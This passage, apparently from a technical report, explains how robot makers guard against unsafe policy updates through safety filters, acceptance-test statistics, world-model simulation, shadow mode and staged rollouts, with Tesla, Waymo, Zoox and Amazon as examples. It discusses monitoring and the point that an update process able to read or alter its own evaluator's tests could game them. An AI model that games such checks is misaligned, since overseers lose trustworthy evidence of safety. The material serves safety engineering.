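| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Agarwal also ran the *VLSA* filter on the still hazards and measured collisions in 30.8% of attempts, close to the original result. The improvement is large and repeatable, but the filter is far from guaranteeing safety, since the robot still disturbs the hazard in about a quarter of attempts.

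The theorem in *VLSA* guarantees that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, as long as the system picks the right obstacle and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. In practice the system sometimes chose the wrong object, located it badly or underestimated its size. Parts of the arm outside the guarded gripper could also hit things.

Agarwal measured how much of the problem comes from sensing. In one test the hazard moved 30 centimetres during the attempt. Without the filter, the robot disturbed it in 46.0% of attempts. A filter that never updated the hazard's position reduced this to 30.3%, and one that tracked the hazard reduced it to 22.4%. With perfect information about the hazard's shape and position, the figure was still 18.4%, so better cameras alone would not solve the problem. The filter also leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded, and it only approximates how the forearm will move.

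When no available command satisfies the rule, Agarwal's software runs the policy's original command and records the event. This removes the protection when the robot is in the most trouble, so a tested backup controller would be a better default. An arm on a table can stop instead, but even stopping can fail if a person is walking into the arm.

Avoiding the hazard can also prevent the robot from finishing its job. In the tests with stationary hazards, the share of attempts that avoided collisions but failed at the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm. *VLSA* suggests that such failures occur because the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, where the policy behaves erratically. Agarwal adds that the policy can't account for a correction until it next plans its movements.

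Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Agarwal's filter took at most 2.2 milliseconds for 99% of steps on a laptop processor, compared with 177 milliseconds for each call to the policy. The filter also needs no retraining when the policy changes, as long as the two are kept separate. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's attention, the record of which parts of an image influence its output, to locate hazards for the filter. On a robot that learns, an update could then disrupt both the policy and the filter.

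### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Factories have long protected workers by cutting a robot's power when something goes wrong. That works for an arm bolted to the floor. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that adding an external safety controller to Digit, the company's two-legged warehouse robot, created a new hazard, because the robot fell over if communication with the controller failed.

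Agility then moved the safety controller onto a dedicated industrial computer on board the robot, separate from the main software. It also added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors stay powered until the robot has safely stopped. When Agility published its account, all the Digits it had deployed still worked behind physical barriers.

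The company's next model, Digit 5, is meant to work without them. It weighs 129 kilograms, ten times as much as the robot Yang and colleagues used. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, a separate safety controller will make it move around people, stop, or sit down if someone gets too close. Sitting is a safe state that the robot can reach without falling if it has time. Agility expects to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027, so there is no public record yet of how well this works.

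Some falls will happen anyway. Agility told IMechE, the British engineering institution, that if Digit falls while its systems are working, it catches itself with its arms. That protects the robot, but not necessarily someone standing beside it. Stacker reports that Agility's co-founder, Jonathan Hurst, thinks humanoids in homes are more than ten years away.

According to The Robot Report, Digit's onboard safety controller meets Performance Level d, a grade in the standard for machine safety controls. The grade means that the safety function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. It covers only how reliably the equipment carries out its function, so showing that the robot's cameras will recognize a person kneeling behind a pallet requires separate evidence.

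The chip company NVIDIA sells the hardware that Digit 5 will use to detect people. NVIDIA says the safety processor in its Halos for Robotics platform has its own power, clock and connections, and is physically isolated from the processors that run AI models. A fault in a learned policy should therefore not stop the safety software from running. One version of the platform adds cameras around the building, so the system can slow or stop a robot that has not yet detected an approaching worker.

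The same design can switch protections off. In NVIDIA's example, a forklift's own sensors misidentify the walls of a trailer as obstacles and bring it almost to a standstill. When the building's cameras confirm that nobody is nearby, the system mutes the forklift's onboard protection so that it can work at full speed. The system restores the protection as soon as somebody enters the area, but this depends on the cameras detecting them.

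### Detecting when the system is out of its depth

To reduce this risk, NVIDIA adds a failure detector, a program that raises an alarm when another program's output may be unreliable. It checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data, such as a warehouse after a light has failed. An alarm turns the forklift's onboard protection back on, so the system errs on the side of safety.

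A detector can also monitor the policy itself. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu and colleagues train one on the internal signals of a vision-language-action model to predict whether the current attempt will fail. They designed it to work on tasks that were not in its training data, which matters for a robot with open-ended skills. But each update to the policy changes the network that produces those signals, so the maker would have to recheck the detector and perhaps retrain it. The detector also predicts only whether a task will fail, not whether the robot will do harm along the way.

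### How a good shield can hide a bad update

A shield that catches most mistakes makes it harder to notice that the policy is making more of them. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 steps and the shield misses one dangerous action in 100. A dangerous action then gets through once in 100,000 steps. If an update makes the policy propose one every 50 steps, one gets through every 5,000 steps. The shield works as well as before, but 20 times as many dangerous actions get through, and a short test might not include an accident.

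The obvious remedy is to count corrections. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the recovery policy's share of the steps fell as the robot learned to walk efficiently, so a sudden rise in that share would have been a useful warning.

But the number of corrections does not always change when the policy does. Agarwal compared the standard policy with a faster, less precise version. With the filter on, the faster version succeeded 4.2 percentage points less often in the test with the 30-centimetre movement. The collision rate barely changed, and the filter corrected about a quarter of the steps in both cases. Agarwal concludes that the geometry of the scene determined how often the filter acted. A fleet operator who watched only collisions and corrections would have missed the drop in the success rate.

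The size of the corrections and the situations in which they happen may be more informative than their number. A maker can also switch the shield off and run each new version in simulation, where mistakes hurt nobody. That would show what the policy itself has learned and how much its safety now depends on the shield.

### New skills and hazards that depend on meaning

A shield still works after the policy's weights change, but it can become wrong when the robot's job changes. A robot that balances on two legs spends much of its time in states that the shield for ordinary walking treats as emergencies. This may partly explain why the recovery policy still controlled two thirds of the steps at the end of that experiment. A filter that keeps an arm away from people would stop the arm from helping someone put on a coat. Agarwal limits the method to objects that the robot should never touch and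 says that tasks involving contact need other rules.

Humanoid makers face the same difficulty. Quartz (2026) reports that freezing whenever a person comes near makes it almost impossible for a robot to pass someone a tool or share a load. The robot has to determine what it may touch and how hard it may push.

Some hazards don't depend on distance or force. "Do not hand a child hot tea" is a simple rule for a person, but a robot could break it while moving slowly and gently, with every joint inside its limits. The same movement would be fine with an adult or with cold tea. To apply the rule, the shield would have to detect that the cup holds hot tea, that the person is a child, and that the robot is about to hand over the cup.

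One approach is to have a language model judge the meaning and a filter enforce the result. *Your Model Already Knows* cites work by Brunke and colleagues that applies barrier functions to constraints of this kind, such as not carrying a cup of water over a laptop. Once the language model has identified that risk, the filter can keep the cup out of the space above the laptop. Handing tea to a child is harder to express as a limit on movement because it may be wrong at any position or speed, so the shield would have to block the whole task.

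The filter relies on the model to identify the hazard correctly. In 6 of Agarwal's 624 simulated attempts (1%) with the 30-centimetre movement, the model gave a plausible but wrong name for the hazard, and the filter guarded a different object. The model made the same mistake each time, so a fleet would repeat it wherever that object appeared. These errors did not show up in the overall collision rate. The task was also easier than it would be in a home, because the model could sometimes choose from a short list of likely hazards.

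Benchmarks with a wider range of dangers have produced worse results. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Yin and colleagues gave language-model agents hazardous household instructions in a simulator. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the detailed instructions. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark (2025), partly from hospital injury reports, to test whether models could tell acceptable robot behaviour from unacceptable. The best combination of model and written rules matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time.

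Models have improved a lot since then, so newer ones would probably score higher. But the two benchmarks measure different abilities. A model may correctly answer, when asked, that hot tea is dangerous for a child, and still plan to hand the child hot tea when told to bring everyone a drink. It therefore makes sense for a shield to check safety in a separate step before the robot acts, using a model that did not write the plan.

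The maker then has to decide whether that second model should learn too. If it stays frozen, a bad update to the policy cannot damage it. But the policy will learn new skills after the shield was last tested, so the maker has to test both the shield and the policy on each one.

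## Testing a new robot policy against the old one

An acceptance test can catch a bad update that a shield would hide. Before release, the maker runs the new policy on the robot's jobs and compares it with the old one. Physical trials are slow, so these tests tend to be short and can easily miss a small regression.

### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. To detect a fall in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, a tester needs roughly this many attempts with each version:

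n = 6.2 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 6.2 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in success rate and a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. Detecting the drop from 79% to 51% in AgiBot's four-robot phone-packing fleet would take about 32 attempts with each version. Detecting a drop from 95% to 90% would take about 340 with each. At two to three minutes per attempt, that larger test would take 23 to 34 robot-hours in total, not counting resets.

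That smaller fall still doubles the number of failed jobs. If the tester stopped at 50 attempts each, the new version, though worse, would score at least as well as the old one 22% of the time. About 150 attempts with the new version would be enough if the tester knew the old version's success rate exactly. But that rate changes with lighting, wear and the way people reset the table, so running both versions side by side is safer.

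Dangerous failures should be much rarer than failed jobs. If n attempts produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A policy that never fails in 120 attempts could still have a true failure rate of 2.5%. The best phone-packing policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* failed twice in 120 attempts, so its true failure rate could be just over 5%.

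Suppose a robot injures someone once in 100,000 jobs, and an update makes this ten times as likely. A test of 120 attempts has about a 1.2% chance of including an injury. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester would need 300,000 attempts without an injury. That would take AgiBot's 96-robot fleet, which finished 24 attempts a minute, almost nine days of continuous work. Even then, a test with nobody near the robots could not injure anyone. Testers can instead compare things they can measure often, such as contact force or the arm's speed near a dummy. Evidence about the injuries themselves has to come from robots in service, as it does for robotaxis on public roads.

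### Blind trials in random order

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then fine-tuned copies of it on single tasks. The team compared these copies with policies trained from scratch on one task each. A robot maker could use the same design to compare an update with the version it replaces.

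For each starting scene, an operator ran every policy once, in random order, without knowing which was which, so a change in the light or a worn gripper would affect all the policies about equally. A picture of the intended scene, laid over the live camera image, helped the operator put every object back in the same place. The team ran 50 real attempts for each combination of task, policy and test condition, and 200 in simulation, for a total of 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

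Operators also answered yes-or-no questions about each attempt, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the recorded outcome in 2.3% of those they checked. That error rate is low, but almost half the size of a five-point regression.

On average, the fine-tuned policies beat those trained from scratch. But in simulation under ordinary conditions, the fine-tuned policy was significantly worse at one of 16 familiar tasks, turning a cup upside down. It succeeded in 33.5% of 200 attempts, and in 89 attempts the robot never left its starting position. With different lighting, textures and camera positions, the robot no longer froze on the cup task, but the fine-tuned policy did significantly worse at stacking plates. A tester who looked only at the average would have approved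 this policy, and one who used a single set of conditions would have missed one of the two regressions.

Scoring each task separately makes a false alarm more likely overall. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of 16 tasks, an update that changed nothing would trigger at least one false alarm 56% of the time. The Toyota team acknowledge that they did not correct for this across tasks. Cutting the chance of a false alarm on each task to 0.3% would correct for it, but detecting a fall in the success rate from 95% to 90% would then take about 700 attempts per task and version, or more than 22,000 in all.

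After the trials, the Toyota team found that an error in their code had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they checked the effect in a smaller set of simulations. They also warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they rely on too few trials.

Their results apply to particular sets of weights, and training the same policy again could give a different result. This limitation matters more to researchers comparing methods than to a maker deciding whether to release one finished set of weights, but the maker has to repeat the test after the next round of training.

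### Stopping a test early

A tester who checks the results as they come in will be tempted to stop as soon as the difference looks convincing, which makes false alarms more likely. If two policies are equally good, a standard 5% test checked at five evenly spaced points produces a false alarm about 14% of the time.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a method that lets a tester compare two policies after every pair of attempts, one with each policy. The tester first chooses a maximum number of pairs and an acceptable chance of a false alarm. STEP divides that chance evenly among the pairs, so a 5% limit and a maximum of 50 pairs allow 0.1 percentage points per pair. Before testing begins, the software calculates which scores would justify stopping after each pair. The tester stops when either policy is clearly better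 or when the maximum is reached.

| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum attempts per policy | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping up a spill: unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Folding a towel: early and late versions of one policy | 56%, 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket (simulation) | 40%, 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: more and less clutter | 59%, 68% | 100 | No decision |
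| Putting a carrot on a plate: two different policies | 68%, 76% | 100 | No decision |

STEP saved most of the work when the gap between the two policies was large. In the carrot tests, the leading policy changed as attempts accumulated. Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming a gap of eight or nine points would take about 500 attempts per policy, roughly ten times the usual number in robotics.

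The guarantee assumes that the starting conditions are independent draws from the same distribution. A tester can approximate this by choosing scenes at random. If the robots later work in kitchens unlike the test kitchen, the result is weak evidence of how they will perform there.

### Who has to prove what

The carrot tests ended without a decision. A maker could release the update because nobody has found a regression, or keep the old policy because nobody has shown the update to be as good. For machines that can hurt people, the second choice is safer, because under the first a maker could get more updates approved by testing less.

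This approach requires a margin, because no finite test can show that two policies are exactly equal. Suppose the maker will tolerate a loss of up to five points from a success rate of 95%. With about 300 attempts per version, the test has an 80% chance of approving an update that is just as good as the old policy and a 5% chance of approving one that is five points worse.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built this burden of proof into reinforcement learning. The user chooses a minimum performance J_min and an accepted risk δ. If J(π) is the expected reward under policy π, the algorithm guarantees that

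Pr(it returns a new policy with J(π) < J_min) ≤ δ

If J_min is the old policy's performance, the chance of releasing a worse policy is at most δ. When no candidate passes, the old policy stays in place. The guarantee covers only one update. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected the upper bound on the risk over k updates to kδ. With δ at 5%, that bound reaches 100% after 20 updates.

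Reward may leave out the harm that matters most, however. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, extended the idea to harms that the user defines. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user writes each harm as a function g that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

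Pr(g(π) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For a kitchen robot, g could be the share of attempts that include a hard knock, minus 0.05. A Seldonian test then works as follows:

1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate policy on one part.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper bound on g.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise, keep the old policy.

Suppose the second part consists of 120 attempts with the candidate, and δ is 5%. If one attempt includes a hard knock, the upper bound on the knock rate is 3.9% and the candidate passes. If two do, the bound is 5.2% and the old policy stays, even though the measured rate is only 1.7%. The candidate may well be safe, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to show it.

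A Seldonian test sets the same kind of limit on harm as SafeVLA, but also requires a set level of confidence that the new policy stays within it. A bad policy is then less likely to pass just because its trials happened to cause no harm. Someone still has to define the right harm to measure.

Behdin and colleagues point out that keeping the old policy is not always safe either. If a new floor surface makes the robots' wheels slip, for example, the maker could slow the robots down or take them out of service until an update passes.

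None of these published tests used a working robot. The 2015 paper tested its method on a small grid, a simulated car climbing a hill, and digital marketing data. One application of the 2019 method was insulin dosing, but the researchers were not ready to test it on people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors*.

### Judging a new policy from old recordings

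A maker would prefer to judge an update without running it at all. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same three authors as the 2015 paper, calculates a lower bound on a new policy's performance from recordings of other policies. The standard technique for this is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recordings that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a recorded attempt is

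W = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Multiplying the reward in each recording by its weight, then averaging the results, gives an estimate of the new policy's average reward. The method requires the old policy's probability for every recorded action. It fails if the new policy takes actions that the old one never would, or if the surroundings have changed since the recordings.

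Long tasks make the weights extremely uneven. The AgiBot policy that Wang and colleagues trained makes about 240 choices in a four-minute task. Suppose each choice is between two movements that the old policy makes equally often, while the new policy makes one 55% of the time and the other 45%. A thousand recordings of the old policy carry about as much information as 92 attempts with the new one. With a split of 60 to 40, it takes about 12,000 recordings to match a single attempt. Old recordings can therefore help test short tasks and tiny updates, but not a robot that has learned to do a long task differently.

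### Testing inside a generated video

Simulation allows far more attempts, and nobody gets hurt. But in a conventional simulator, engineers have to model every object and its physics, and making the images realistic can take months. The Toyota team's simulator also underestimated how often the real robots would succeed at turning a mug the right way up, apparently because it cut off slow attempts that would have succeeded.

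A world model avoids much of this engineering. It is a network trained on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will see after each action. The policy acts on the predicted images, the model predicts the next ones, and the cycle repeats. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the video generator Veo to do this for a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions reworded, misspelled or in another language. People judged each eight-second video a success or a failure, and the team compared the results with more than 1,600 real attempts.

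The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team also edited the starting images to add toys, change the background or replace the object to be moved. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would be the hardest of these changes. The correlation between predicted and real success across the changes was 0.86.

The simulator's ranking error in that test was 0.06, or six percentage points. To calculate it, take the largest real difference in success rate that the simulator put in the wrong order for each type of change, then average those differences. The simulator is accurate enough to show which changes are hardest for a policy, but too coarse to detect a five-point regression.

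The simulator was more useful for finding dangerous behaviour. The team generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close it. The team recreated these scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same. One confirmed example is enough to reject an update, so a simulator can be useful for finding such behaviour even if the success rates it predicts are wrong.

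The Gemini team list several limits. Contact with small objects was hard to simulate, and in one video a new object appeared out of nowhere. Eight seconds is also far shorter than most household jobs.

### Where high correlations mislead

Papers on newer world models report closer agreement with reality. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats agreement between predicted and real success rates as the main test of a world model used to evaluate policies. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two rates across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies.

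Correlation does not measure whether the success rates are right. A simulator that halved every success rate would have a perfect correlation of 1. The line fitted to *ProWorld*'s results, in percentages, is

predicted success = 0.82 · real success + 10.5

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 19% of the time, and a fall from 95% to 90% would appear as a fall from 88% to 84%. A maker would therefore have to correct the scores before comparing them with a fixed standard.

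A small average error can be just as misleading. In *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026), the older of two world models reproduced none of the real successes in 105 attempts, while the newer one reproduced a third of them. The older model's estimates of the policies' success rates were still off by only 7.6 percentage points on average, because the real robots rarely succeeded.

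Some of these evaluations also do not match what an acceptance test has to do. The evaluations in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and of the skeleton-based model replayed actions that policies had already chosen, so the policies did not react to the generated images. A policy that has never run on a robot has no recorded actions to replay.

The direction of the error varies too. Veo made the policies look worse than they were, whereas both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline world models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. This mistake is dangerous in an acceptance test because it hides the failures the test is meant to find. The paper's own model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, but this was measured against a conventional simulator, not real robots. Training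 on extra information about the physical state of the scene may also help. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), it raised the average correlation with real results from 0.60 to 0.89, though the gain was small on one of the four tasks.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models show policies failing for the right reasons, mainly by comparing them with a conventional simulator. The failures included choosing the wrong object or step and carrying out the right step badly. The models' estimates of how often these failures occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while two runs of the reference simulator differed by only 6 points. An engineer relying on a world model might therefore fix the robot's planning when the real problem is its grip.

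The world models also underestimated how easily a policy can fail. The test used pairs of similar scenes, chosen because a small change in an object's position, angle or size sharply reduced the success rate. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model predicted a smaller difference than the simulator showed. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

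On this evidence, a maker can use a world model to reject bad updates early and to choose which scenes to test on real robots, but a pass in the world model is not enough to approve an update. The maker also has to recheck the world model against real attempts as the policy changes, because newly learned movements may take the robot into situations missing from the world model's training data.

### Old skills in new combinations

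A regression suite is a set of tests that every new version must pass, so that old faults do not return unnoticed. For a robot with a fixed list of jobs, the suite can cover every job, the accidents and near misses recorded so far, and safety behaviors such as slowing down near a person.

When a robot gains a skill, the test suite has to grow, so overall scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. A version that averages 94% on 20 tasks may be no worse than one that averaged 96% on 15 easier ones. Zhou and colleagues propose either running the older versions on the expanded suite or comparing versions on a fixed subset of tasks. They also keep the evaluator separate from the robot's own check on its updates. The part of the system that produces updates should not be able to read the evaluator's tests, train on them or change them.

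The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. A robot with 20 skills can perform 380 ordered pairs of different skills, and a twenty-first skill adds 40 more. Testing each of the 380 pairs 50 times would take 19,000 attempts, or about 800 robot-hours at two and a half minutes each. Even if a pair never failed in 50 attempts, testers could conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 6%. Testing pairs of skills also doesn't account for nearby objects and people. For example, closing a laptop is harmless unless something, such as a pair of scissors, is lying on the keyboard.

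For a general limit, such as one on contact force, attempts at every skill can count towards the same test. With 50 clean attempts at each of 20 skills, the upper bound on the overall rate of excessive force is 0.3%, but the bound for any single skill is still about 6%.

A maker can also draw jobs at random from the fleet's recent work, including the combinations customers ask for. If the new policy does 300 of these jobs without a failure, its failure rate across that mix of work is probably below 1%. The maker can then add tests for combinations that are rare but could cause serious harm, such as carrying a hot pan through a room where a child is playing. Random sampling keeps the number of tests manageable as the robots learn more skills, but it misses any job that a customer teaches the robot after the maker draws the sample.

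## A bad update caught within a day: Tesla's driving software in October 2021

No practical acceptance test will find every fault, so running a new version on the first robots is still part of testing it. In a staged rollout, the maker keeps that first group small until it knows more. On a Saturday night in October 2021, Tesla sent a faulty version of its driving software to nearly 12,000 cars, then withdrew it the next day.

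The software, Full Self-Driving (Beta), was a driving aid that a human had to supervise. Claims Journal (2021) reported Tesla's statement that it did not make a car autonomous. Tesla's engineers produced each version centrally, and the driving policy in the car did not change between releases. The case is publicly documented in detail because a carmaker that fixes a safety defect over the air must also file a recall notice. InsideEVs quotes that rule from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

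### From release to repair in two days

Tesla had announced version 10.3 for Friday, 22 October. Its internal testers then found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights, and chief executive Elon Musk postponed the release, according to Gadgets 360 (2021). Tesla released the update late on Saturday, which apparently left less than a day to test the repaired version.

Complaints began on Sunday morning. Cars warned of collisions when nothing was in the way, and some braked for no reason, which put them at risk of being hit from behind. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* quotes descriptions of the update as "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

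NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) contains Tesla's account. Within hours, the company cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, switching the two safety functions back on in each car that installed it. By Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the corrected version.

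The fault arose when a parked car woke from Sentry Mode, in which its cameras watch the surroundings, or from a standby mode that lets the owner summon it. One of the car's two onboard chips sleeps in these modes. The update disrupted communication between the chips as the sleeping one woke, so the neural networks that process video on that chip ran irregularly. The networks sometimes estimated a negative velocity for other vehicles, which presumably made a car driving ahead seem to be coming closer. A test drive that began with both chips awake would not have triggered the fault.

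Musk argued that public betas exist because no internal team can test every hardware configuration in all conditions. The beta group was small compared with the 765,000 US Teslas that NHTSA was then investigating over Autopilot, the company's older driving aid. But Tesla's chronology doesn't mention a smaller group within the beta that received the update first.

The emergency measures also left some cars without automatic emergency braking until the correction arrived. This braking acts much like a shield around the human driver, and switching it off was reasonable with a human at the wheel. On a robot working alone, switching off a faulty shield would leave only the policy, so the robot should stop instead.

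Tesla could also repair this fault quickly because it was an ordinary software bug. If a policy has learned to brake too late, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Fixing it often requires another round of training, which can cause another regression.

### Running a new version without letting it act

A maker can test an update in shadow mode before it controls any robot. The new version receives live sensor data and records what it would have done, while the old version keeps controlling the machine. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this step after offline and simulated tests and before a limited release. It recommends full deployment only after the maker has also tested the monitoring and the rollback.

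Suppose a warehouse robot running the old version stops two metres from a pedestrian, and the shadow version would have stopped at one metre. Engineers can find that difference in the log without putting anyone at risk. In Tesla's case, shadow mode could have recorded the false braking decisions without braking, if the new version had gone through the same wake-up on the same chips.

The log becomes less informative once the two versions disagree. If the old version steers right around a pallet and the new one would have gone left, the log doesn't show what would have happened on the left, and the next image comes from a position the new version would not have reached. Shadow mode therefore tests single decisions well but long sequences badly, so it is less useful for testing laundry folding than pedestrian detection.

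In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried a staged process on a simulated robot arm whose skills were separate software modules. Each new version of a skill had to pass compatibility checks, a test in isolation and a period in shadow mode before it took control. The compatibility checks covered whether the rest of the system could still call the skill, whether the safety rules still constrained it, whether its behaviour had drifted, and whether the arm could still recover from its failures.

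Over six rounds of upgrades, immediate replacement gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. The staged process had no unsafe activations and a success rate of 67.4%. Shadow mode revealed 40% of upgrade regressions that the isolated tests alone missed. The loss of 5.5 points in task success seems small for avoiding every unsafe activation, although the experimenters designed both the faults and the checks.

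### How long a first group has to run

After shadow mode, the maker lets a few robots act on the new version. If a fault occurs at random r times per robot-hour, the chance that N robots show it at least once in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−rNt)

For a 95% chance, rNt must be about 3, so the waiting time is t = 3/(rN). The table is based on the assumption that the robots work around the clock.

| Fault rate | 50 robots | 1,000 robots |
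|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 robot-hours | 60 hours | 3 hours |
| One per 100,000 robot-hours | 250 days | 12.5 days |
| One per million robot-hours | 60,000 hours, or almost 7 years | 125 days |

A larger group of robots reveals faults sooner, but it also produces more of them before the operator can respond. Suppose the operator needs six hours to notice the first fault and stop the robots, and the fault rate is one per 1,000 robot-hours. In that time, 50 robots will produce another 0.3 faults on average, while 10,000 will produce 60. A staged rollout therefore starts with a small group to find the common faults while few robots are exposed, then widens to look for rarer ones. Running ten times as many robots for the same time can reveal faults that are ten times rarer.

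These times assume that somebody notices every fault. Tesla's amended filing with NHTSA lists 11,728 cars and 39 customer reports over the Sunday and Monday, with no known crashes or injuries. That is about one report per 300 cars. At that rate, a first group of 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one report in those two days, and Tesla would have needed about 900 cars for a 95% chance. A maker that wants a small first group should log faults automatically instead of relying on customer reports.

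A single fault also proves little if the old version occasionally had the same fault. The operator needs about 18,000 robot-hours on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one to two faults per 1,000 robot-hours, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Two groups of 50 robots running around the clock would take 15 days to reach that total.

### Deciding when to widen

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes an example of releasing an update for robots that open vials. A small group of robots runs the new version in supervised trials while others stay on the old one for comparison. The operator sets the criteria beforehand, including contact force, human interventions and recovery time. Setting them in advance matters because a team that has spent months on an update will be tempted to explain away its first bad results.

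The operator widens the release only after the group has run under enough of the relevant conditions, such as warm motors and repeated cycles. Hours of operation alone are not enough, as Tesla's wake-up fault illustrates. The operator also separates the results by hardware to catch a regression that affects only one gripper model. If caps start slipping more often, the operator stops the rollout, and each affected robot secures what it is holding before leaving service.

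*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several self-driving companies, found no universal threshold for moving software to the next stage. The companies decide partly by judgement, combining engineers' assessments with test numbers and benchmarks, and they may release the software only for a restricted set of conditions.

### Staging at Waymo, Zoox and Amazon

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo explains that its Safety Board approves both a release and how it reaches the fleet. Each release has a written plan for phased deployment across vehicles and cities. Waymo monitors the cars more closely at the start to check whether they perform as the review predicted.

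The board also caps the total mileage and divides it among cities, because the same software may face heavier rain in one city than in another. A cap limits the harm from undetected faults. For example, if a fault causes one collision per million miles, a limit of 200,000 miles keeps the expected number of collisions to 0.2. Waymo can suspend all or part of the service, and Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked a deployment or restricted an active one. They leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't judge whether the stages are long enough.

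Before every safety-relevant release, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, updates its estimate of total risk and compares it with a target. It then tests the new software in converted cars, with trained people monitoring it, before approving it for driverless cars (Zoox, 2026). By contrast, the first people to drive with Tesla's update were customers. A Zoox executive quoted in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) says the company began with a small fleet and compared the fleet's actual performance with the predictions.

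Zoox has driven about 3 million autonomous miles, compared with more than 100 million for Waymo, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Even if a certain kind of accident never happened in Zoox's 3 million miles, its true rate could still be one per million miles. Those 3 million miles also cover more than one version of the software.

A rare fault can stay hidden for weeks, as a July 2026 recall shows. Zoox's public-road robotaxis had been running the recalled software since 23 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June, 58 days later, an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar events. If one event in 58 days across 105 cars reflects the true rate, a two-week trial with ten cars would have had about a 2% chance of catching the fault.

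Amazon's warehouse robots make it easier to collect large samples. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) compared an old and a new way of choosing where suction cups grip a package, with a million picks each at test stations that resemble Amazon's warehouse operations. The new method cut missed picks from 2.23% to 1.80%, but the share of attempts that lifted several packages at once rose from 0.84% to 0.89%. Detecting a rise that small takes roughly 425,000 picks with each version, according to the formula for acceptance tests.

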